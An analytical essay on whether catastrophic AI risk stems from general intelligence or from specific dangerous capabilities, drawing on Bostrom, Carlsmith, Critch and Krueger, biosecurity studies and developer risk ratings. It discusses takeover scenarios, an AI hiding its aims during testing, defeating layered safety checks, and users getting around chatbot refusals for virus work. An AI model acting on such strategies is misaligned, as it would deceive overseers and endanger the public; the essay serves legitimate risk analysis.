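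The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Critch worked, made a stronger claim when it announced the paper (CHAI, 2020). It described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence, more likely to come first, and sufficient for a substantial existential threat. Prepotence requires less breadth, but it also requires that nobody can stop the system, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't. CHAI's claim that prepotence is more likely to come first is therefore a prediction and doesn't follow from the definitions.

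Defining danger by its effects also has a practical drawback, since nobody can directly test for an irreversible effect. Critch and Krueger themselves list failing to recognise prepotence before deployment among the mistakes that could lead to disaster. Regulators would still need a list like Sotala's to know which capabilities make a system prepotent.

### Mediocre systems with too much access

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. He thought large language models had little to do with AGI, but he was still alarmed by what he called "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable but widely deployed systems that aren't especially good at anything. Companies were starting to connect such models to other software so they could act in the world. Marcus argued that the critical variable is power, often in the form of access, since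 a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

He suggested that terrorists who used language models, perhaps along with mass-produced propaganda, could help set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. He gave no detailed account of how either would happen and said nobody knows how likely either is. But he did establish that an estimate of danger based only on a system's skills is incomplete, because a weak model that controls a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

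This supports part of the capability lens, because a person can take the risk seriously without believing that AGI is near. But Marcus's examples are GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which can attempt almost any task that involves text. Companies want to connect such models to everything largely because the models can do a little of everything. They would have no reason to give a chess program the same access, since it couldn't do most of those jobs. Breadth can therefore add to the danger even in systems well below AGI, because it gives people a reason to put them in charge of more things.

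An opinion article, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, goes further and suggests that a superintelligence might be less dangerous than a limited system. A superintelligence would know that it depends on electricity, chips, cooling and human technicians, so it might see that a war on humanity would be self-defeating. The article describes "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives" as the greater concern, because they might not realise this. If that were true, catastrophe would be more likely in futures with only the dangerous capability than in futures with a general superintelligence. But this dependence gives a superintelligence a reason only to delay an attack until machines can maintain the power stations and chip factories themselves, and the article itself says the dependence will last only "for the foreseeable future".

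### Is AGI too vague to be useful?

Critics of using AGI to analyse risk often conflate three claims: that "AGI" is a vague term, that danger from narrow capabilities will come sooner, and that catastrophe doesn't require AGI. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about AI and national security, put the objection about vagueness most directly. Apart from the competing definitions, they argue that AI skills develop too unevenly for there to be a clear finish line. In 2024, for example, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would base policy on three capabilities instead:

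- highly sophisticated cyberattacks
- expert-level virology
- fully autonomous AI research and development

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, made much the same point in a February 2026 speech, which Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*. Bengio said that the idea of AGI reaching human level had become "meaningless", and he expected systems that would be extremely stupid in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, rather than one unified capacity. It adds that AI may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one field.

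These are good reasons not to make a law or a safety plan depend on the day that AGI arrives, but they aren't reasons to think that breadth is harmless. Nobody can name the day on which a person becomes old, but age still affects the risk of dying. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects a single ladder of intelligence, but its definition still allows one system to achieve a broader range of goals than another. Researchers can also define AGI more precisely. In the same year as *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks helped write the definition that relies on adapted intelligence tests, which isn't vague even if others reject it.

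Specific capabilities need definitions as well. "Expert-level virology" could mean answering examination questions, solving problems in a laboratory or helping an amateur to make a weapon, and a model might do one without the others. But researchers can design a test for each meaning. For example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest testing whether amateurs in a controlled setting could use AI to create powerful biological or cyber weapons. It is hard to think of an equally direct test for the danger of AGI as such.

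Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang keep the idea of general intelligence, though. They still use the word "superintelligence" and expect superintelligent systems to emerge once AI takes over AI research. They list autonomous AI research as a dangerous capability partly because it could lead to a general superintelligence. The other two capabilities on the list could do harm directly. For one of the three items, then, an analyst using this list would be studying the AGI problem under another name.

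### Would narrow dangers come sooner?

Transformer argues that narrow capabilities could pose threats long before anything like general intelligence appears, and that the high bar for AGI makes it easy to put off thinking about risk. Bengio said in his speech that AI might already have dangerous capabilities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that an AI could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't drive a car or fold clothes. But a system that can write software, plan attacks and explain virology is already very broad, so it would pose a danger before AGI without being narrow. Records of which systems have acquired dangerous skills, discussed later, can help show how often this happens.

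Governments have less time to prepare for a danger that comes sooner, which is a reason to act on it first even if a later risk is larger. What they learn from it may also help with the later one. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggests asking when things will "get crazy" instead of when AGI will arrive, and Transformer recommends this approach. Her question directs attention to AI's effects on society, but it is even less precise than asking when AGI will arrive. Forecasts about specific skills, such as when a model will be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, would be easier to check.

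### Can a catastrophe happen without AGI?

A single realistic example of narrow AI causing a catastrophe would be enough to show that catastrophe doesn't require AGI. Critch and Krueger say it is "conceivable" that AI could cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning, and their virus analogy makes that plausible, but conceivable events can be very unlikely. Transformer compares a narrow system to a toddler with a gun, which illustrates how it could be deadly but doesn't settle whether it could cause a catastrophe, since a toddler with a gun can't kill ten million people. Biological weapons are the most promising example, but the argument depends on evidence about what an attacker needs besides a capable model.

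Catastrophe could be possible without AGI and still be far more probable with it, so even a convincing counterexample would not show that generality is unimportant. Similarly, smoking isn't necessary for lung cancer but makes it much more likely.

The critics also disagree about whether the claim covers loss of control. Transformer excludes it, but Critch and Krueger think humanity could lose control to a technology that copies itself quickly or manipulates people well, whether or not it can reason about everything else. If they are right, analysing dangerous capabilities only for misuse would miss the risk of a rogue system that isn't general.

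### Capabilities or intelligence?

Some AI safety researchers advise people to discuss catastrophic risk in terms of "capabilities" or "competence" rather than "intelligence", and to say "superhuman capabilities" instead of "superintelligence". Listeners often connect intelligence with consciousness or real understanding, but an AI that overpowered humanity would be just as dangerous if it understood nothing. Listeners may also dismiss a risk because nobody can define "intelligence".

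Describing risk in terms of dangerous capabilities is a change of vocabulary and doesn't mean that researchers should concentrate on narrow systems. The researchers who recommend this approach are mainly worried about losing control of systems that are good at many things, including long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception. They accept that developers could in principle produce these skills separately, but expect them to improve together as models get larger.

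Critics usually reply that the new vocabulary hides this connection. Deception could be a by-product of other skills. A program that learns to play chess well might learn to mislead its opponent, and a language model good at predicting what people believe is better placed to deceive them. If deception is listed as a separate capability, people will ask why anyone would build an AI that is good at it, and may assume that developers can leave it out. A term such as "general problem-solving ability" makes it clearer why the skills might come together. Supporters can answer that several companies openly say they are trying to build AI that is good at everything, which would include deception, whatever term people use.

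Some estimates of risk depend heavily on whether an AI's skills improve together. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person argued that an AI would have to be close to the best in many areas to conquer the world, and that this was very unlikely because hardly any human is. Another replied that general-purpose AIs would probably improve in all those areas together. Suppose that a takeover requires five skills and that an AI has a one-in-ten chance of having each. The probability that it has all five is one in 100,000 if the chances are independent, but one in ten if the skills always come together.

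A strong link between skills would not by itself refute the capability lens. Once researchers have measured every dangerous skill in a system, they may learn nothing more about the danger from knowing why those skills improved together. The link matters most for skills nobody has thought to test and systems nobody has built yet, where a general improvement may be the only warning.

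## The case that generality changes the risk

Suppose two AI systems design pathogens equally well. One is a specialised biology program that does nothing else. The other can also write software, negotiate with suppliers and learn unfamiliar subjects. If capability screens off generality, the two systems should be equally dangerous. People who start from AGI think the second is much more dangerous, because it could do so much more with the same skill. In symbols, they think P(C | G) is well above P(C | N without G). G stands for general superintelligence, but most of their reasons also apply, more weakly, to broad systems that fall short of it.

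### Planning across fields and around obstacles

To turn a pathogen design into an attack, somebody also has to get materials, do laboratory work, avoid attention and release the result, and a specialised design program can't help with any of that. A skilled attacker could supply the rest, but without one the design would go unused. A general system could plan the whole sequence and notice when a choice at one stage would cause trouble at a later one. This makes catastrophe more likely because people who want to do harm could rely on the system for expertise they lack, and a system acting against everyone's wishes would no longer need a human partner.

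Generality also helps a system get around obstacles. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant worried about an AI that only traded shares but did it so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person and sign paper, before it let one player become that dominant. The reply is convincing because the program can only trade. Once the markets close, it can't lobby the regulator or start a shipping company. Its owners could, if they already had the money, but then the general ability would come from them.

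Having several methods to try at each step can make a plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has five steps and any one method has a 50% chance of working at each step. A system that knows only one method per step completes the plan about 3% of the time. A system that can try up to three independent methods per step completes it about 51% of the time. If each failed attempt also has a 50% chance of alerting someone who then stops the whole plan, the second system's chance drops to 12%, still about four times the first system's. The advantage would shrink further if the methods tended to fail for the same reason.

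So the value of flexibility depends heavily on whether defenders get a warning and can act on it. An attack that is over in one step gives a general system little chance to adapt, which fits the earlier point that a narrow system is better suited to a single sudden attack than to a long struggle.

### Acquiring missing skills

Testing shows what a system can do today. For a specialised program that is usually enough, since people would have to retrain or rebuild it before it could do anything very different. But a system that can learn new fields may have a skill next month that it lacked during the test. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that any AI able to increase its own intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach", because "the system can develop new cognitive modules and skills as needed". He includes empathy and political judgement, which people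 often assume a computer can't have.

Bostrom names six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world, and calls them cognitive superpowers.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's actions, escaping control |
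| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, escaping control |
| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance systems and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. A program that could outdo any individual hacker would count towards N, but it wouldn't have the hacking superpower.

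Intelligence amplification is special among Bostrom's six superpowers because an AI that is good enough at AI research can build the other five. An AI that starts out poor at dealing with people might design a module that models them better, and so become persuasive. Skill at chess doesn't lead to other skills in this way, because a stronger chess program is no better at designing programs. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI hardly needs the other superpowers at the start. It may acquire any it lacks while it improves itself, before it prepares in secret and finally acts openly.

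The other superpowers might also lead to amplification. One reader in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that a superb manipulator could talk human researchers into improving it, and that hacking or business skill could raise the money to hire them. This seriously complicates the view that only AI research is worth watching. But the manipulator would rely on people who might refuse or talk to one another, and this route would probably be slower.

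An AI may be able to design a skill without having it. To become good at persuasion, it would need to find out what persuades people, and to become good at virology, it would need laboratory results. Some of that information is in books, but some comes only from experiments that take time and leave traces. The argument that generality changes the risk is strongest for skills such as hacking, which a system can practise on copies of real software.

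Bostrom also thinks that much narrower abilities could be enough in favourable circumstances. He defines a threshold that a set of capabilities passes if a patient, unified actor with no opponents could eventually use it to take over much of the reachable universe, and he thinks strength in only a few narrow areas would pass it. But an actor with no opponents doesn't face most of the problems that make flexibility useful, so we can't infer much from this about an AI that has to overcome human opposition first.

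It is also disputed whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom argues that humans came to dominate other animals because their mental faculties were slightly better, so a much greater intelligence could be extremely powerful. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, objected that brains had grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, with no such effect. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith has a similar worry about comparisons with chimpanzees, which are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

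Some members of the reading group thought that human power came from storing and passing on knowledge. People 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but very little of our power. Another participant replied that early humans had still spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both views may be right. If human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, an AI trained on a large share of what people have written would start with an advantage that early humans lacked. Whether the AI could use that knowledge would depend on how well it could apply it to situations nobody had written about.

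### All the sciences at once

The most ambitious version of the argument concerns research. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from April 2023, sets its own threshold, "STEM-level AGI", to avoid arguing over whether GPT-4 was already an AGI. The term means an AI with the kind of ability that lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics). Evolution never selected humans for being good at either. The brain evolved to solve other problems, and the same abilities turned out to work on all the sciences.

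AlphaGo reasons very well about Go but lacks this machinery. It can consider only sequences of board positions, and reasoning about the physical world involves different kinds of problems. The essay gives the example of open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre. It predicts that people will automate this task only after they have STEM-level AGI, though it accepts that somebody could in principle build a narrow system to do it.

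The main argument that breadth adds power is that all the sciences together can do much more than the sum of what each can do alone. A medical MRI scanner, for example, depends on nuclear physics, superconducting magnets, image-processing mathematics and medicine, and a researcher who knew only one of these could not build it. Human teams combine sciences too, but their members have to find one another and explain their fields to each other. If a dangerous technology needed the same sort of combination, separate tests of skill in each science could underestimate a system that was skilled in all of them. Such a system might then create a danger that nobody had thought to list.

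Generality could change the risk most in AI research. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes the point at which AI systems become as competent as human AI researchers as a critical threshold, and expects runaway progress after it. The essay on AGI ruin similarly predicts that STEM-level AGI will far surpass human scientists almost at once, because any one of several advantages could be enough. A computer can hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory, its owners can give it more hardware, and engineers can optimise it directly for science, whereas evolution never optimised people for science.

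The essay again bases its estimate of how fast this would happen on the year in which programs overtook the best Go players, but computers played chess for decades before beating the world champion. If AI takes several years to pass through the range of human scientific ability, people will have a good deal of time to use near-human systems to find flaws in their defences and to study how such systems fail. Generality would then still raise the risk, but by less than if a superintelligence arrived in a world that had never seen anything like it. Research can also help defenders, so the case for a net increase in risk has to assume that attackers or uncontrolled systems benefit sooner or more.

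The same essay argues that the danger lies in plans themselves, and that people who focus on self-awareness or "agents" are looking in the wrong place. Its example is a plan for inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain in software. The essay says that if somebody randomly chose one of the plans that would succeed and carried it out, it would almost certainly kill everybody. Success takes a lot of knowledge and technology that could also do other things, and plans work more reliably if they gather resources, including those people use, and remove possible threats, including people.

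If this is right, a system could be dangerous without wanting anything, because it produced plans good enough to achieve something that hard. The argument also explains why a narrow skill is less worrying, since a protein-design program never has to plan how to secure its own electricity. But developers train systems on human writing and keep the versions whose answers people like, so they aren't choosing plans at random. The essay replies that today's methods shape only a system's surface behavior and still produce something closer to a random plan than to a plan by brilliant humans. Most of its case for extreme danger depends on that claim about how well training works. Someone who rejected the claim could still accept that a broad system can plan things a narrow one can't.

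### Modelling the people in charge

Carlsmith comes at the same question by asking what a system would need in order to seek power. His answer has three parts:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
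- Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

A narrow system can plan in pursuit of an objective. A chess engine does so, though only on a board, and a military program could conceivably do the same on a simulated battlefield. Such programs lack a model of the world that includes the people running them. A chess engine can't resist being switched off, because nothing in its model of the game represents a switch.

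Carlsmith separates power-seeking from ordinary accidents. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system with strategic awareness and the wrong objectives might work against the clean-up. It could also behave well during testing, as the AI does in the secret phase of Bostrom's scenario. Evidence on whether present-day models ever do anything like this is discussed later. Such behaviour could change the probabilities a lot, because safety measures are usually designed on the assumption that faults won't adapt to them. If three independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous faults, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But a system that understood the checks and could predict which behaviour each one looked for might get past them all for the same reason, and the three failure rates could then no longer be multiplied together.

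A good model of people also has benefits. A system that understands what its users mean is less likely to cause a disaster by following an instruction literally, a mistake one would expect of a narrower program. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and Carlsmith is concerned with systems whose objectives are already wrong.

None of this requires AGI. A system has to be broad enough to understand its own situation, but it needn't be able to write symphonies or prove theorems. So much of the extra danger from generality might appear at capability levels well below superintelligence. Since futures without a superintelligence can still contain quite general systems, comparing P(C | G) with P(C | N without G) could make generality look less important than it is. It would be more informative to compare narrow and broad systems of equal skill.

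### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as three separate properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems with high levels of all three, the same combination that makes humans so effective. In March 2025 he thought existing systems typically fell short in at least one. Some were very capable but narrow, some general but in need of constant supervision, and others autonomous but limited in scope.

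The claim is that the properties interact, so it can be true even if each is fairly harmless alone. A superhuman drone pilot can race without human help but can't do anything else. A brilliant chatbot that needs approval for each step can give terrible advice, but a person has to act on it. A system that combined the drone pilot's autonomy with the chatbot's breadth could do many kinds of tasks without anyone approving its steps. Aguirre calls powerful systems that don't combine all three properties "Tool AI", and he expects their risks to be governable, like those of other powerful technologies.

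His division also shows why simply comparing broad systems with narrow ones can mislead. Companies want general systems to do whole jobs, so they have a reason to give them more autonomy. If general systems then turned out to cause more harm, the autonomy would account for some of the difference. A fair test would compare a general system with a narrow one that had equal freedom to act. The distinction matters a lot to a policymaker if companies could keep the breadth and withhold the autonomy, though it may not matter much if they nearly always grant both together.

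Aguirre warns of dangers besides loss of control. He expects superhuman AI to spread the ability to create new weapons and to concentrate power in a few companies, and he says many of the risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. A good chatbot under human supervision could contribute to some of these risks, so the triple overlap is more useful for identifying systems that might escape control than systems that might be misused.

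### Is generality only a longer list?

A defender of the capability lens can grant nearly everything so far and still be unconvinced. Long-range planning, recovering from failure, learning a new subject, predicting what an overseer will do and carrying out AI research are all capabilities. An evaluator could add these five to the list, next to virology and hacking, without referring to generality.

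Advocates of the AGI lens have partly conceded that intelligence isn't a single scale. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is how he treats the concept of intelligence. But Bostrom allows that his argument doesn't need a single scale, and that one could instead represent "a cognitive ability profile as a hypersurface in a multidimensional space", meaning as many separate scores. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to Davis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees with Davis and adds that even programming ability might break down further, for instance into finding code that meets a set of constraints and testing the code efficiently.

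One of two common replies is that the capabilities on the list arrive together. That wouldn't refute the capability lens, and it could even make a short list more useful, because evaluators could roughly estimate all the other scores from a few. The link is mainly a problem for someone who hopes to remove a single dangerous skill without changing the rest of the system.

The better reply is that the list of capabilities has no end. Unlike "designs pathogens", the entry "learns new subjects" covers an unlimited number of other capabilities that nobody has listed. An evaluator can test how quickly a system learns ten subjects and still not know what it will do with an eleventh, or with a combination of three. If the list included such an entry, it would screen off generality only because generality was already on the list.

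Experiments could settle part of this. Evaluators could fix a list of dangerous skills, score many models on it, and use the scores to predict how well each model does on simulated tasks that a different team designs afterwards. They could then add a measure of general ability, such as the model's average performance on ordinary work unrelated to harm. If the predictions improved, the list would be missing something relevant, and if they didn't, it would already cover whatever matters about generality, at least for tasks of that kind. Evaluators could also train a model without any virology and measure how long it takes to learn the subject from textbooks. If it took only an afternoon, a low virology score would be very weak evidence that a model is safe.

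Both experiments would be hard to interpret. Models with high scores on the list tend to be broad, so researchers might find few pairs that match in dangerous skills but differ in breadth. No simulation can include the whole world's response to an attack. Still, the dispute is partly about facts, and repeated surprises that couldn't be predicted from the list would be good evidence for the AGI lens.

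### Does conquest take too much generality?

The objection mentioned earlier is that conquering the world would take near-best skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running large organisations all at once. Those who raise it accept that generality would be dangerous but deny that any system will have enough of it. People with high IQs do better than average at all sorts of tasks, but almost nobody outperforms 99.9% of workers in every one of these fields.

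The earlier example covered only independent skills and skills that always come together, but real skills lie between these extremes. Suppose five skills each follow a bell curve. If they were independent, a random person would have a one in a quadrillion chance of ranking in the top thousandth on all five. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the chance would be about one in a million, and with a correlation of 0.9, about one in 5,500. Moderate correlation therefore makes such people a billion times more common, but they remain rare even when the correlation is strong.

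The usual reply is that an AI isn't a random draw from a fixed population. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything on which they could be compared, and later general-purpose systems could keep improving until even the weakest of the five skills was good enough. Sceptics compare this to a child growing from ten to twenty. All the child's skills improve, but adults still specialise, and specialists still outperform others in their own fields. The comparison may understate how far AI can improve, because developers can increase a model's computing power far more than a child's brain can grow. An unspecialised AI might surpass the best human specialists simply by continuing to improve.

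A general AI would have a harder time outperforming the best specialised AIs. Chess engines easily beat chatbots, and a group of specialised defensive programs might likewise beat a general attacker at each separate task. But a chatbot with access to a computer can run a chess engine. The attacker could use specialised tools too, with the general system choosing which one to use.

Ordinary commercial training could also unintentionally remove many of the blind spots that sceptics expect to keep an AI from seizing power. They argue that an AI will be weak at whatever its developers didn't train it to do, and nobody will knowingly train one to conquer the planet. But companies have good reasons to train AI to plan strategy, secure networks, persuade people and manage big organisations, and running a multinational corporation has much more in common with seizing power than playing chess does.

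The sceptics' best point is that conquest depends on relative ability. A general system far more capable than any human would still struggle against thousands of equally capable systems working for people who wanted to stop it. A clumsy early attempt by a weaker AI would also alert everyone and make the next attempt harder. The danger would then come less from generality itself than from one system, or a group of systems acting together, getting well ahead of the rest. An AI that lost such a contest could still kill ten million people first, and it might not need nearly as much general ability to do that.

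## Whether one capability is enough for catastrophe

If a specialised program can only design pathogens, people must carry out the rest of an attack. Whether one dangerous capability is enough for a catastrophe therefore depends on how much of the remaining work they can do themselves.

### The division of labour between user and tool

Carlsmith looks for planning and strategic awareness inside the AI system because his subject is AI that seeks power on its own. In a case of misuse, the user can supply both. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no goals or plans of its own. Its makers spent years planning and spying, and built it for one task. Stuxnet contained no AI, but a state could use a superhuman hacking program in the same way.

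The people and the program together have everything on Carlsmith's list, so the attack still takes general intelligence. But that intelligence is human, and the world already has plenty of it. Screening off depends on whether also giving the program general intelligence makes success more likely.

Whether people direct the systems or a system acts autonomously also matters for prevention. People who work together have to recruit, communicate and buy things, so the police have a chance of noticing them, and the threat of punishment may deter them. One person can direct only a limited number of systems at a time, whereas thousands of copies of an autonomous system could work without anyone directing them.

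AI could help an attacker at three levels. A system with a human expert's knowledge could help make existing weapons. A narrow system with superhuman design skill could help create new ones. A general superintelligence could do both and also plan and carry out the attack. At the first two levels, people still do most of the work. Unless they can do it, we can't assess the risk from the system's capability alone and ignore how general it is.

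For some weapons, materials are a bigger obstacle than expertise. Someone who knew exactly how to build a nuclear bomb would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Biological weapons worry analysts more because the equipment is cheaper and knowledge is a larger part of the difficulty. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money in the 1990s and tried to use anthrax, but it grew a vaccine strain that killed nobody. It seems that AI could have supplied the knowledge the cult lacked. A broad assistant that could look over the whole project might have pointed out that the cult was growing the wrong bacteria, but a program that designed better pathogens wouldn't have.

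### What biological AI systems contribute

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* distinguishes general-purpose language models from biological design tools, which learn from biological data such as genomes or protein structures and propose new sequences or molecules. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American policy research organisation RAND, treats AI agents as a third group. Each kind of system helps with a different part of a project.

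| System | What it can contribute | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Biological design tool | New sequences or molecules with a chosen property | Everything before and after the design |
| Chatbot | Explanations of published research, plans, suggestions about why an experiment failed | Checking the answers and all physical work |
| Agent | The same, plus running software (including design tools) and coordinating tasks | Physical work, unless someone connects it to an automated laboratory |

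In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI design tools had helped to compose a complete, working genome for the first time. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that process genomes much as a chatbot processes text. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. These viruses infect bacteria, not humans. Hindustan Times adds that a fairly small model can do this kind of work after further training on high-quality biological data, so a would-be designer may not need the computing power of a leading AI company.

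Evo designed working viruses even though it can't negotiate, write a business plan or explain a failed experiment, which is good evidence that a narrow system can do the design step. But skilled biologists had to build the viruses and test which ones worked. The result doesn't show how hard it would be to design a virus that spreads among people, or whether anyone without a good laboratory could use such a design.

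In a similar example from chemistry, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes how researchers turned a drug-discovery model towards toxicity and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The model was narrow and its output alarming, but a list of molecules is far from a weapon. The same article reports that many scientists think present safeguards are sufficient. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, is more worried about the new viruses and argues for putting several layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrates a working AI-enabled weapon.

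Organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff are best placed to exploit a design tool. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, relaying a Guardian report, says experts consider such organisations the more immediate risk. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, explains there that AI would amplify these groups' expertise without removing the need for it. A chatbot's broader knowledge would add less for them, because they could hire people who had it.

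The known attempts at misuse involve general chatbots, but they are weak evidence of the danger. Digi24 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some found ways around the restrictions after Claude refused. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the researchers' purpose is uncertain. In an earlier case, Indian police investigated a suspected plot in which a doctor and others allegedly used chatbots to learn about a poison, but it isn't clear that the answers helped them.

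Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained the materials or done the laboratory work unsupervised. According to the article, the nearer danger is likely to come from systems that make each stage easier for people.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The threat would be much larger if AI could make up for a beginner's lack of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random had the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google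 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

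The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the results in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

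In the model's estimate, AI made completing the three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, again with a wide range. That is less than if small gains on separate tasks had multiplied. If AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process, as they would in a real project.

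One explanation for why the AI didn't help more is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, the task that Hong and colleagues had expected to depend most on tacit knowledge. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

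The explanation matters because a better model would correct wrong answers but might not remove the need for practice. The participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and users may get better at asking for help. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows how far a determined person can get, although explosives, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive.

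### What developers report about biological risk

AI companies publish assessments of new models, called system cards. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, describes the lower one, CB-1, which concerns known types of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new types. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a model would reach CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon.

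Anthropic's 2026 cards place its strongest models between CB-1 and CB-2. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The card's text in *Claude Fable 5* calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same two ratings in July and concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic judged in June, with some uncertainty, that the help it could give to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons was limited.

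These ratings don't necessarily conflict with the laboratory trial. The models are newer, and a company may treat a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that a beginner can succeed with it. The ratings are also the developer's own judgement. MCNAIR's review notes that the company relies heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work, and that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. Most people also can't use the models in the form the ratings describe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for September explains that Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

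Even CB-1 is broader than a single skill such as playing chess. To help someone obtain and use a weapon, a system has to explain several kinds of work and notice when a plan is going wrong. That is narrow compared with human thought as a whole, but a design tool alone couldn't do it. If "one capability" means help with an entire weapons project, then one may well be enough for a catastrophe, but only because the term then covers a fairly wide range of skills.

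### Ten million deaths and extinction

The working threshold for catastrophe is ten million deaths, or about one person in 800. Extinction requires the death of everyone, including people on remote islands and people who go into hiding.

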